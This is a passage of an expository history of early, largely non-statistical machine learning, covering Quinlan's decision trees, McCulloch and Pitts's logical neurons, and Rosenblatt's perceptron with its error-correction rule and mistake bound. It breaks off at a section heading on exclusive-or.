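# Machine learning before statistics: logical neurons, checkers, decision trees and rule learning from the 1940s to the 1980s

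## Learning from examples, and what makes a method statistical

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs which improve with experience. Since the 1990s most of its methods have been statistical, meaning that a program fits a model to a sample of data and researchers judge the model by how often it errs on new data. Between the 1940s and the late 1980s many researchers instead wanted a program that would find the correct logical description of a category, in terms a person could read and check, or one that would play a better game than its author. In *On Machine Learning*, the editorial that opened the journal *Machine Learning*, Langley (1986) saw a bias in the field towards symbolic representations over numeric ones, though the bias did not exclude numbers.

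The proposal to teach a machine instead of programming it in full goes back at least to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). The British mathematician Alan Turing was asking how to prepare a computer for the "imitation game", in which an interrogator must tell a machine from a person by questions alone. He guessed that a satisfactory player would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", he remarked, and he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

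Turing sketched two kinds of child machine within a page or two of each other. In the first, a reward makes the behaviour that led up to it more probable, and a punishment makes it less so. He had built such a machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching methods too unorthodox to count the experiment a success. He also noted that a teacher who can only reward and punish can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. The second kind would start with a complete system of logical inference and would store propositions marked as established facts, conjectures or statements by an authority. Mitchell (2026) points out in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* that Turing did not have an algorithm by which such a machine would learn.

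### Examples, concepts and hypotheses

Much of the work that followed gave programs a narrower task than developing as a child does. A program received cases with the correct answers attached and had to find a rule that gives those answers. Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) illustrates the task with fourteen Saturday mornings, each labelled P if it suits some unspecified activity and N if it does not.

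| No. | Outlook | Humidity | Windy | Temperature | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny | high | false | hot | N |
| 2 | sunny | high | true | hot | N |
| 3 | overcast | high | false | hot | P |
| 4 | rain | high | false | mild | P |
| 5 | rain | normal | false | cool | P |
| 6 | rain | normal | true | cool | N |
| 7 | overcast | normal | true | cool | P |
| 8 | sunny | high | false | mild | N |
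| 9 | sunny | normal | false | cool | P |
| 10 | rain | normal | false | mild | P |
| 11 | sunny | normal | true | mild | P |
| 12 | overcast | high | true | mild | P |
| 13 | overcast | normal | false | hot | P |
| 14 | rain | high | true | mild | N |

Each row is an *example*, a case given to a learning program, here with its correct class. (Older papers also use the terms "object" and "instance".) Outlook, temperature, humidity and windy are *attributes*, properties that every example has, each with a fixed set of possible values. The *concept* is the yes-or-no category that the program must learn to recognise, in this case "mornings of class P". The fourteen examples make up the *training set*, and nine of them belong to the concept.

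A *hypothesis* is a candidate description of the concept, and the *hypothesis space* is the set of all descriptions that a program can express. Mitchell (1997) writes X for the set of possible cases, c for the target function that sends each case to 1 or 0, H for the hypothesis space and D for the set of training examples. For the Saturday mornings, X has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 members, one for each combination of values, and D covers 14 of them. The learner must pick a member of H that agrees with c on all 36 mornings, including the 22 whose classes are not given.

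Descriptions need a language. *Propositional logic* deals in whole statements, each true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". "The outlook is sunny" is such a statement. One rule that fits the table is:

(outlook = overcast) or (outlook = sunny and humidity = normal) or (outlook = rain and windy = false)

All four overcast mornings are P. Humidity separates the sunny mornings by class, and wind separates the rainy ones, so the rule classifies all fourteen mornings correctly without using temperature. A rule of this form, an "or" of several "and" clauses, is in *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF. Any concept over these attributes can be written in DNF, because in the worst case one can list its members, one clause each.

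The choice of language determines what a program can learn. If each hypothesis must be a single "and" clause, there are 145 possible hypotheses for the Saturday mornings, counting the one that rejects every morning, and none of them fits. The nine P mornings between them take every value of every attribute, so the only clause that covers all nine has no conditions, and it also covers the five N mornings.

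*First-order logic* adds variables and relations, so a description can refer to things without naming them, as in "X is a parent of Y" or "block X stands on block Y". By contrast, Quinlan called the attributes of the table a "zeroth-order language". Sammut recounts in *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming* that in the 1970s the researcher Steven Vere used the full house in poker as a concept for a program to learn. A full house is three cards of one number and two of another. In first-order logic that description is nearly the whole definition, with a variable for each of the two numbers. A propositional description whose attributes are the numbers on the first card, the second card and so on needs a separate clause for every case. There are 13 choices for the three matching cards, 12 for the pair and 10 ways of arranging them in the hand, so it needs 1,560 clauses.

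### Why the examples do not settle the rule

Applying a rule is deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, if every overcast morning is P and this morning is overcast, then this morning is P. Learning a rule from cases is *induction*, and the rule may be false even if it fits every case observed.

The gap is easy to measure in the Saturday mornings example. Each of the 22 missing mornings could be P or N, so 2²², a little over four million, different concepts agree with every row of the table. Exactly half of those concepts put any given missing morning in P. For example, the three-clause rule above puts an overcast, cool morning with normal humidity and no wind in P, while a hypothesis that lists the nine known P mornings and rejects everything else puts it in N. Both fit the training set perfectly, so the fourteen rows give no reason to prefer either answer.

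Philosophers knew of the difficulty long before there were computers. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described the leap from observed cases to a general rule as a habit. Tom Mitchell, who has worked on machine learning since the 1970s, told Smith (2026), in *Demystifying Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, that however many white swans a person has seen, "all swans are white" does not follow without some further assumption. Mitchell holds that machines also need a further assumption to go beyond their data. A program's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the examples equally well. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell (1980) argued that a learner cannot do without one.

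Quinlan's own bias was to prefer the simpler of two rules that both fit the training set, because he thought it more likely to capture some structure in the problem. He called this a common-sense use of Occam's razor. The preference is reasonable, but which rule is simpler depends more than it may seem on the language used to write them. A full house in poker, for example, is simple to describe in some notations but very complicated in others.

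Some early confusion came from not separating the possible cases (36 mornings) from the possible descriptions of a concept. In *The Terminology of Machine Learning*, Langley (1986) complained that authors used "generalization" both for deriving any description from examples and for moving from a narrower description to a broader one. Researchers who mixed up the two meanings could conclude that every learner must start with a narrow description and broaden it, when a program can just as well start with a broad description and narrow it.

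### Three senses of "statistical"

The label "non-statistical" needs more care than any of these terms. Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor (1994), in *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification*, reported on a European project that ran about twenty learning procedures on about twenty data sets, and so had to sort the procedures into families. They characterized statistical approaches by their use of an explicit probability model. Such a model gives the probability of each class, not just a predicted class. They used "machine learning" to mean automatic procedures based on "logical or binary operations". They acknowledged that the division was inexact, since statisticians and machine-learning researchers had developed decision trees (branching sequences of attribute tests that end in a class) in parallel.

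The word "statistical" covers three separate properties. A method may assume that its examples are drawn at random from some probability distribution, it may estimate or output probabilities, or its makers may judge it by the error they expect on new cases. A method can have any one of these properties without, or almost without, the others.

Quinlan thought that his family of programs dealt satisfactorily with two kinds of training set, neither of which had to be a random sample. One is a historical record, such as the patient files of a clinic. Its frequencies give a reliable picture of the world, but rare cases may be missing. The other is a set of instructive cases picked by an expert, who leaves out repetitions and includes rare cases. The proportion 9/14 in the fourteen Saturdays would be evidence of how often mornings are suitable if the examples came from a diary, but would reflect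 only the teacher's choices if a teacher composed them.

Early machine learning and statistics often differed on what a class is. Michie and colleagues contrasted two cases. In a forecast, such as whether interest rates will rise, the class is a random variable, and two identical situations may turn out differently. When a factory defines a faulty item as one whose measurements fall outside set limits, the class is a function of the attributes, so an exact rule exists and the learner only has to recover it. Much early work treated classes as functions of this kind. If two training examples had the same attribute values but different classes, Quinlan called the attributes "inadequate" for the task. A statistician would accept such a pair as normal and estimate how often each class occurs with those values.

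Estimating probabilities is another matter, and here a method's inner workings can differ from its output. Quinlan's program ID3, which builds decision trees, returns a bare P or N. Yet to choose its tests it treats an arbitrary morning as P with probability 9/14 and N with probability 5/14. Conversely, a classic of statistics can end in a bare verdict. Michie and colleagues applied Fisher's linear discriminant, one of the oldest statistical classifiers, to petal measurements from 150 irises of three varieties. It divides the plane with straight lines and names the variety on each side; six flowers land on the wrong side. A small decision tree for the same flowers gets three wrong. (That is no verdict on the two methods, since these are the flowers from which both rules were made.)

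A method can involve probabilities even when it appears to have none. In *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Quinlan and Rivest (1989) imagined sending the class column of the Saturday table to someone who already has the other columns. They defined the best tree as the one that makes the message shortest, counting the bits for both the tree and its exceptions. Finding this tree does not require estimating any probabilities. But they showed that it is also the most probable tree given the data, if longer trees are treated as less probable in advance and longer lists of exceptions as less probable given the tree.

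Quinlan and Rivest distinguished two meanings of the "best" tree. It could be either the smallest tree that classifies the known examples perfectly or the tree with the lowest error rate on new objects. These goals can conflict because a smaller tree that makes some mistakes on the training set often does better on new cases than a perfect tree, which may have fitted accidental patterns in the training data. Quinlan and Rivest aimed for low error, though they conceded that the distribution behind the examples may be unknown "or may not even exist". Without some source of future cases, expected error has no definite value.

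In 1980 few researchers in the field would have described learning this way. Thomas Dietterich, who was a graduate student then, told Mitchell that researchers believed their learning problems had "a right answer", which was a particular logical expression. If a program found a different expression that was just as accurate on the training data, they counted it as a failure. They also had no settled idea of a separate test set. Dietterich also recalls Quinlan turning complete tables of chess endgames into small decision trees without losing anything. Those tables already held every position, so there were no new cases for the trees to get wrong.

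The early methods meet the three criteria to different extents, so "non-statistical" is a matter of degree. ID3 calculates with probabilities, but its examples may not be a random sample. The checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s used arithmetic rather than logic, scoring each position by a weighted sum of board features. However, the score was not a probability, the positions came from the program's own games, and the test was whether it could beat Samuel. Mitchell's version spaces, from his doctoral work of the 1970s, barely meet any of the three criteria. The program keeps every hypothesis that agrees with the examples so far and finishes when one is left. Leslie Valiant's 1984 standard, that a learner should probably be approximately correct, assumes random examples and bounds the error on new ones, but the hypotheses may be plain logical formulas.

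### A chronology, 1943 to about 1990

Most of the dates below follow Mitchell, Sammut and Quinlan.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1943 | Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treat neurons as logical propositions |
| 1950 | Turing proposes to educate a child machine |
| 1956 | The psychologists Bruner, Goodnow and Austin publish *A Study of Thinking*, on how people learn categories |
| 1958 | Frank Rosenblatt describes the perceptron, a network of simplified neurons with adjustable connections |
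| 1959 | Samuel reports on his checkers program |
| 1964 | Ranan Banerji proposes first-order logic as a language for concepts |
| 1966 | Hunt, Marin and Stone publish their Concept Learning System, the ancestor of ID3 |
| 1969 | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert prove limits on what a single-layer perceptron can represent |
| 1970 | Patrick Winston's program learns the concept of an arch from line drawings; Gordon Plotkin works out how to generalise in first-order logic |
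| 1973 | Ryszard Michalski introduces a logic for descriptions that people can read |
| 1979 | Quinlan publishes ID3 |
| 1980 | Carnegie Mellon University hosts the first machine-learning workshop |
| 1984 | Valiant publishes his theory of learning; Leo Breiman and colleagues publish a monograph on decision trees |
| 1986 | The journal *Machine Learning* begins; networks with several layers of neurons return to favour |
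| 1987 | Ronald Rivest introduces decision lists, ordered rules of which the first that applies gives the answer |
| 1990 | Quinlan publishes FOIL, which learns rules in first-order logic |
| 1991 | Stephen Muggleton gives inductive logic programming its name, as probabilistic methods begin to spread through the field |

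## The neuron as a logical proposition: McCulloch and Pitts, 1943

Warren McCulloch, an American psychiatrist and neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician of about twenty, wanted to show that a network of nerve cells can carry out propositional logic. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated the firing of a neuron as a statement that is true at some moments and false at others, and the wiring between neurons as the "and", "or" and "not" that join such statements. Their simplified neuron was the first *threshold unit*, a device that fires when enough of its inputs are active. This work, the earliest in this line, contains no learning program, but later researchers looked for ways to make the unit learn.

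### From mental atoms to nerve cells

McCulloch came to the idea from psychology. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, traces it to 1923, when he began to look for a smallest mental event, which he named the "psychon". A psychon would either happen or not happen, it would happen only if its cause had happened, and it would propose this to the psychons that came after it. Around 1929 he decided that the impulses of neurons might be such events. Physiologists had found that a neuron fires only if its stimulation passes a threshold, and that the impulse, once started, does not depend on how strong the stimulation was. A neuron therefore has two conditions, as a proposition has two truth values. (Most of this early history rests on McCulloch's own recollections, written decades later.)

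McCulloch had little training in mathematical logic and could not work out how to analyze closed loops of neurons. In a loop, each cell can excite the next until the activity returns to where it began, which seemed to McCulloch to make an event one of its own causes, as Piccinini (2004) explains in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*. Pitts had the technical skill that McCulloch lacked. He attended classes at the University of Chicago without enrolling, studied logic with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and joined a group led by Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who wanted a mathematical biology modeled on mathematical physics. The two men met in 1941 or early 1942, and Pitts moved into the McCulloch family's house.

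Rashevsky's group had been publishing mathematical theories of neural networks for years before McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper, where many accounts start the history of neural networks. The group used differential equations that related the intensity of a stimulus to the frequency of impulses. According to Piccinini, McCulloch and Pitts were new in using logic, together with Turing's notion of computation.

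### Five assumptions and a firing rule

McCulloch and Pitts made five physical assumptions:

1. A neuron either fires or does not fire.
2. A fixed number of synapses, the contacts through which other neurons act on it, must be active at nearly the same time to make a neuron fire. This number does not depend on the neuron's earlier activity or on where the synapses lie.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
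4. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that moment, however strong the excitation.
5. The structure of the net does not change with time.

The third assumption divides time into equal steps of one synaptic delay, a little over half a millisecond, and all the neurons keep in step. In modern notation, let x_i(t) be 1 if neuron i fires at step t and 0 if it does not. Let w_ij be the number of excitatory synapses that neuron j has on neuron i, and let θ_i be the threshold of neuron i, a whole number of at least 1. Then:

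x_i(t) = 1 if Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t − 1) ≥ θ_i and no neuron with an inhibitory synapse on i fired at t − 1; otherwise x_i(t) = 0.

The rule does not apply to input neurons, because signals from outside the network determine when they fire. Four small circuits, each with a threshold of 2, are the building blocks for everything that follows.

| Unit | Synapses on the output neuron | The output neuron fires at t if and only if |
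|---|---|---|
| Delay | two excitatory from A | A fired at t − 1 |
| OR | two excitatory from A, two from B | A or B (or both) fired at t − 1 |
| AND | one excitatory from A, one from B | A and B both fired at t − 1 |
| AND-NOT | two excitatory from A, one inhibitory from B | A fired at t − 1 and B did not |

No single neuron can compute a plain "not", which would require it to fire merely because another neuron did not. When all its inputs are inactive, a neuron's sum is zero, which is below any threshold.

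### A cold object that feels hot

The paper's one worked example is an illusion of the skin. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, while a longer touch produces only a feeling of cold. McCulloch and Pitts wanted a net that behaves in this way. Neuron 1 is a heat receptor and neuron 2 a cold receptor. Neuron 3 stands for the sensation of heat and neuron 4 for the sensation of cold. They supposed for simplicity that cold must last two steps to feel cold, and wrote N₂(t) for "neuron 2 fires at step t". The requirements are then:

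N₃(t) if and only if N₁(t − 1), or N₂(t − 3) and not N₂(t − 2)

N₄(t) if and only if N₂(t − 2) and N₂(t − 1)

To build the net, one starts with the innermost part of the formulas and works outwards. Both formulas depend on what the cold receptor, neuron 2, did one step earlier, so the first part is a delay neuron, a, which copies neuron 2 one step late. Neuron 4 is an AND unit fed by a and neuron 2, so it fires when the cold has lasted two steps. An AND-NOT unit, b, is excited by a and inhibited by neuron 2, so it fires when the cold has just stopped. Neuron 3 is an OR unit fed by neuron 1 and b. The net has two receptors, two sensation neurons and two neurons in between.

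The firing rule gives the following history for a touch lasting one step and one lasting two. The heat receptor does not fire in either case.

| Touch | Neuron | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2 (cold receptor) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | a (delay) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | b (cold has just gone) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | 4 (feels cold) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
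| | 3 (feels hot) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Longer | 2 (cold receptor) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | a (delay) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | b (cold has just gone) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | 4 (feels cold) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | 3 (feels hot) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The brief touch works as intended. The longer touch first produces cold, with no heat beforehand, but the last column shows the heat neuron also firing one step after neuron b registers the end of the touch. By the printed formula, every cold touch ends in a brief sensation of heat, although the paper describes only cold for the longer touch. To fix this, neuron 3 should respond to a cold touch only if the cold receptor was also silent at t − 4, which limits the heat response to touches of exactly one step. One more delay neuron, excited by a and inhibiting b, adds this condition.

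The slip does not affect the method, and it shows an advantage of writing the behaviour in logic, since anyone can check the formula step by step. McCulloch and Pitts did not claim to have found the real circuit in the skin and brain. They noted that other assumptions about the receptors would give other nets that produce the same illusion.

### What a net without loops can compute

The first three theorems turn this example into a general method for nets in which no chain of synapses leads from a neuron back to itself.

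Theorem I gives a way to derive a formula for each non-input neuron from the structure of the net. Such a neuron fires if, one step earlier, a set of its excitatory synapses large enough to reach the threshold was active and all its inhibitory neurons were silent. Writing an "and" clause for each such set and joining the clauses with "or" gives the firing condition in disjunctive normal form. One then replaces each non-input neuron named in the formula with its own formula, and repeats this until only input neurons remain. The process ends because the net has no loops.

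Conversely, by Theorem II, any formula built from statements about the inputs with "or", "and", "and not" and "one step earlier" has a net that realises it. One builds the net from the innermost bracket outwards, as with the illusion. Each unit takes one step, so signals on shorter paths may need delay neurons to arrive with the others. The final neuron may give its answer a few steps late, which McCulloch and Pitts still counted as a success.

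Theorem III settles which formulas of ordinary propositional logic fall into this class. Take any combination of statements of the form "input p fired n steps ago". A net without loops can realise it exactly when the combination is false if all those statements are false. "A or B but not both" passes the test, and one can build it from two AND-NOT units that feed an OR unit. "A if and only if B" fails, because it is true when both are silent, and a silent net stays silent. (An extra input that always fires would remove the restriction.)

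The mathematician Stephen Kleene (1951) illustrated the size of this class in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. He considered two input neurons over the last three steps. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible records of their firing, and an "event" is any set of these records. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible events, half, or 2⁶³, exclude the record in which neither neuron fired at any step. Kleene showed that for each of these 2⁶³ events there is a net whose last neuron fires two steps later if and only if the event has occurred. The net uses delay neurons to preserve earlier inputs, one neuron for each record in the event, and a final OR unit.

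This is the neural counterpart of describing a concept by listing every member, with one clause for each. It always works but can use far more neurons than necessary. In one of Kleene's examples, the event includes 40 of the 64 records, so the standard net needs 40 neurons in its middle layer. A short formula about just one of the inputs describes the same event and gives a much smaller net.

### Loops, memory and Turing machines

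A net without loops responds only to a stretch of the past of fixed length. After that, every trace of an input is gone. A loop removes the limit. Suppose that a neuron M fires if P was true a step ago or if M itself fired a step ago:

M(t) if and only if P(t − 1) or M(t − 1)

Once P has been true, M fires forever, so its firing means "P was true at some time in the past". If "and" replaces "or", and M is firing at the start, its firing means "P has been true at every step so far". A ring of n neurons that passes a single impulse around counts time in cycles of n steps. The time index also removes McCulloch's old difficulty about an event that is its own ancestor, because M at one step depends on M at the step before, which is a different event.

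The drawback is that information about the past is lost. When M fires, one can tell that P occurred but not when, and when an OR unit fires, one cannot tell which input caused it. One can calculate the next state from the wiring and the present state, but in general not the previous one. McCulloch and Pitts drew broad conclusions from this, including that all human knowledge of the world is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time".

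McCulloch and Pitts discussed computation in one short paragraph. A Turing machine, the abstract computer Turing described in 1936, reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. They stated that a net with a tape, and the means to read it and act on it, can compute the same numbers as a Turing machine. Without a tape, they wrote, a net with loops can compute some of those numbers, "but no others, and not all of them". They said these results were easy to show but gave no proofs.

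Later writers often said the 1943 paper proved that neural nets can compute anything a digital computer can. According to Piccinini, the paper contained no such proof and made a weaker claim. McCulloch helped spread the error when he wrote to a colleague in 1948 that the paper had shown that such nets could compute any computable number. The memories of people close to the work are generally unreliable on this subject. Jerome Lettvin, a friend of both men who helped draw the figures, recalled in *Warren and Walter* that neither McCulloch nor Pitts knew of Turing's paper at the time, but their own paper mentions Turing machines by name.

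Like nearly every reader, Kleene found the part of the 1943 paper on loops obscure, so he started again. He asked which events a net can respond to by firing a particular neuron. His answer, published in final form in 1956, was the class of "regular events", which can be described by combining simple input patterns using only alternatives, sequence and repetition. Kleene also replaced the neurons with cells that can each have any finite number of states. He called the result a *finite automaton*, and it turned out to be no more powerful than a net of two-state neurons. A net with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ states, and its current state is its only memory. It can register whether an input has fired an odd or even number of times, but no finite net can register, over histories of unlimited length, whether two inputs have fired equally often, because each possible difference between the two counts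 would need its own state.

The idea was just as useful despite this limit. The computer scientists Rabin and Scott, who named nerve nets as one of the first definitions of finite automata, thought a finite machine might approximate a physical machine better than a Turing machine does.

### Learning as a change of wiring

Learning threatened the theory because, if experience alters the synapses, the fifth assumption is false and a formula that describes the net now may later be wrong. McCulloch and Pitts accepted that learning occurs, describing it as "an enduring change which can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma". They responded with Theorem VII, which states that for any net with alterable synapses of a certain kind, there is a net with fixed wiring, including loops, that behaves in the same way.

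The alterable synapse McCulloch and Pitts considered has no effect at first. If it is active when the receiving neuron fires for some other reason, it permanently becomes an ordinary excitatory synapse. Three neurons can then form a crude version of Pavlov's conditioned reflex. Neuron B responds to food and can always fire neuron C, which causes salivation. Neuron A responds to a bell and has an alterable synapse on C. The bell has no effect until it has occurred together with food once, after which it causes salivation on its own.

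The equivalent fixed net needs one extra neuron, M, and every neuron again has a threshold of 2. M has one synapse from A, one from B and two from itself, so it starts firing when A and B fire together and never stops. C has two synapses from B, one from A and one from M, so it fires if B fired, or if A and M both fired. Before A and B first fire together, A alone gives C a sum of 1. Afterwards, A and M together give it 2. An observer who saw only A, B and C firing could think that C had learned, although no synapse has changed.

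This equivalence shows that propositional logic still describes a net that learns, once the description includes the net's history. It does not provide a way to make a net learn something in particular. Whoever builds the fixed net must know in advance which associations may form and provide a loop for each. In the learning net, a synapse changes because two neurons were active together, whether or not the change brings the net closer to a correct answer, and nothing reverses it. A program that learns a concept from examples needs a rule that connects its changes to its mistakes or successes, such as the one Frank Rosenblatt gave his perceptron fifteen years later.

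McCulloch and Pitts presented the fixed nets as "fictitious" and denied that the formal equivalence explained how real learning works. In their closing pages, they treated a change of wiring mainly as a danger. They wrote that if the net is altered, its activity no longer refers to the facts as it did before, and hallucinations, delusions and confusion follow. Piccinini observes that any alteration counts as a loss of knowledge in a theory where the fixed structure of the net determines what its activity means.

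### A deliberate idealisation and its critics

The first of the five assumptions was closest to the physiology of the time. The others were simplifications, and McCulloch and Pitts themselves presented much of the evidence against them in the paper. Contrary to the second assumption, a neuron that has just fired cannot fire again at once, and its threshold then swings above and below normal before it settles. Experiments had not shown whether inhibition is absolute or merely raises the threshold. McCulloch and Pitts answered these points as they had the point about learning, with theorems showing that a net under one assumption has an equivalent under the other, apart from differences in timing.

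They had no such theorem for the third assumption, that the whole net operates in step. Piccinini regards this assumption as crucial because it allowed them to replace the continuous mathematics of Rashevsky's group with logic. Kleene made explicit the paper's tacit assumption that neurons never misfire, and called it unrealistic. He also thought it implausible that an organism would rely on a single neuron for important information, though he expected that duplicate circuits could make failure unlikely. Some bodily control did not seem digital to him, since the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, a continuous quantity, regulates breathing most of the time.

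Neurophysiologists ignored the theory rather than refuting it. It offered no predictions they could test in a laboratory, and McCulloch and Pitts made no direct use of it in their later experiments. Engineers and mathematicians were more receptive. John von Neumann used the technique in 1945 to describe a digital computer's design, and it survives in the logic gates of computer circuits. The American engineer Claude Shannon had independently shown in 1938 that propositional logic describes electrical switching circuits.

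McCulloch defended the model's lack of realism as a choice, later describing formal neurons as "deliberately as impoverished as possible". In a 1943 letter, he explained that he had left out the malfunctions of the nervous system because they belong to a theory of error, and he wanted a theory of knowledge. His defence follows Rashevsky, who often pointed out that physicists study ideal fluids and material points, which do not exist, and still reach practical results. Kleene similarly argued that the model shows that the nervous system could work in this way, and that the real process may resemble it in important respects.

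That is a good defence of the theorems, which show what very simple parts can do, but it gives much less support to the paper's claims about the mind. McCulloch and Pitts held that the activity of a single neuron is "inherently propositional", so that the basic relations of psychology are those of two-valued logic. But they had chosen their assumptions so that logic would fit. Piccinini objects that a match between the pattern of firing and the pattern of an inference does not show that an impulse means anything, and he finds it ironic that people later cited the theory as evidence that the brain is a computer. McCulloch and Pitts conceded that observed behaviour does not determine the underlying net, since many different nets would behave alike.

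The 1943 model uses no statistics, with no random sample, no probabilities and no allowance for error. Within about five years, however, McCulloch and Pitts wrote in *The Statistical Organization of Nervous Activity* that the "highway to ideas lies through statistical conceptions", which have Boolean algebra as their logical foundation. They now looked for the basis of a general idea in averages over transformed versions of a pattern.

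## Making threshold units learn: the perceptron and its limits

McCulloch and Pitts fixed the wiring of their nets in advance. To make a threshold unit learn, later researchers gave each connection an adjustable strength, or *weight*, and looked for a rule that would change the weights with experience. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed one in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He suggested that if one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes it better at doing so. As with the alterable synapse of 1943, the change does not depend on whether the response was right, but it is gradual. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, simulated a small net of randomly connected threshold units on a digital computer and adjusted its weights until it responded differently to two kinds of input.

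### A brain model with random wiring

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, was inspired by Hebb but thought that Hebb had never produced a model that could predict behaviour. Rosenblatt offered one in *The Perceptron* (1958). It has a "retina" of light-sensitive points, a layer of association units and a few response units. Each association unit receives signals from a random selection of retinal points and fires if their sum reaches a threshold. These connections are fixed, and learning changes only the strength of the signals that the association units send to the response units.

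The Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for a machine of this kind, the Mark I. According to Olazaran (1991), *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, it had 400 retinal points in a 20 × 20 grid, 512 association units with at most 40 inputs each, and 8 response units. In July 1958, before the machine existed, Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation to the press. An IBM 704 received squares at random positions on the left or right of a field and identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. But Olazaran points out that the simulated perceptron treated two images as alike if they overlapped on the retina, so it could not have told squares from triangles of the same size in those random positions.

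Rosenblatt subtitled his paper "a probabilistic model" as a criticism of the logical approach. He described the nets of McCulloch, Pitts, Kleene and others as "logical contrivances for performing particular algorithms". These nets needed exact wiring and timing, which he did not believe brains have, and he denied that any refinement would solve this problem. Since biologists knew only the rough organisation of the brain, he chose to work with "probability theory rather than symbolic logic". In his model, each learned association draws on a large share of the cells, and no single cell stands for a proposition. Losing some cells would therefore weaken every association slightly without destroying any.

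The probabilities in Rosenblatt's theory concern how many association units two images share. P_a is the chance that a given unit responds to an image. The perceptron can learn to recognise a class if a unit that responds to one member has a chance above P_a of responding to another member, and a chance below P_a of responding to an image from a different class. Rosenblatt calculated two success rates, one for the images used in training and one for new images of the same classes. If the images are random dots with arbitrary labels, the second rate stays at one half, the same as guessing. For real classes such as squares and circles, the two rates approach the same limit as training goes on. He thus separated old cases from new ones more than twenty years before 1980, when researchers in logical learning still had no settled idea of a test set.

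### Learning only from mistakes

In most of the 1958 versions, association units gained strength just by being active while the experimenter forced the right response. The method that textbooks now call the perceptron rule changes the weights only after an error, and Rosenblatt was using such an "error correction procedure" by 1962. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, set it out for a single output unit. Let x be the list of inputs, w the list of weights, and y the correct answer, +1 or −1. For each example:

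1. Compute the weighted sum w·x, which is w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on.
2. If the sum has the same sign as y, leave the weights alone.
3. Otherwise replace w with w + yx.

The input x₀ is always 1, so its weight w₀ acts as an adjustable threshold. A sum of zero counts as a mistake. The table shows how the rule learns "A and B", with true written as +1, false as −1, and all weights starting at zero.

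| Step | A | B | Correct answer | Weighted sum | Mistake? | Weights afterwards (w₀, w_A, w_B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | yes | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | yes | (0, 0, 2) |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 2 | yes | (−1, 1, 1) |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | no | (−1, 1, 1) |

On a second pass the unit classifies all four cases correctly, so the weights stop changing. It now computes −1 + A + B, which is positive only when both inputs are true.

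In 1962 the mathematician Albert Novikoff proved a limit on how many mistakes the rule can make. The theorem applies when some set of weights classifies every example correctly. Such examples are *linearly separable*, meaning that a line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, divides the two classes. Let R be the length of the longest input list, treated as a vector, and let γ, the *margin*, be the distance from the dividing surface to the nearest example. Then the rule makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many times it goes through the examples.

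*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives the proof, which bounds the length of w from above and below. Let u be a unit vector that separates the classes with margin γ.

- Each mistake adds yx to w, and yx·u is at least γ. After T mistakes w·u is at least Tγ, so w is at least Tγ long.
- Each mistake changes the squared length of w by 2y(w·x) + |x|². The first term is zero or negative, because the unit has just got this example wrong, and the second is at most R². After T mistakes w is therefore at most √T·R long.

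Together these give Tγ ≤ √T·R, or T ≤ (R/γ)². In the "and" example, R² is 3 and the widest possible margin is 1/√3, so the bound is 9 updates, and the run above took 3.

The bound does not depend on the number of examples or the number of inputs. It also does not require the examples to come from a probability distribution, so it holds even if an opponent chooses them and their order. To derive a guarantee about new cases from it, Mohri and Rostamizadeh have to assume that the examples are drawn at random. Rosenblatt called the perceptron a "probabilistic model", but the best-known theorem about it does not involve probability, so the perceptron belongs partly to each tradition.

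Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff of Stanford published a rule in 1960 that leans further towards statistics. Their unit, the Adaline, adjusts its weights after every example, by an amount proportional to the gap between the correct answer and the weighted sum:

w becomes w + η(y − w·x)x, where η is a small positive number.

This rule reduces the average squared gap, as least squares does in statistics. If no line separates the classes, the weights settle close to a compromise, whereas under the perceptron rule they never stop changing. However, the compromise may misclassify some examples even when a line could separate the classes perfectly.

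### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

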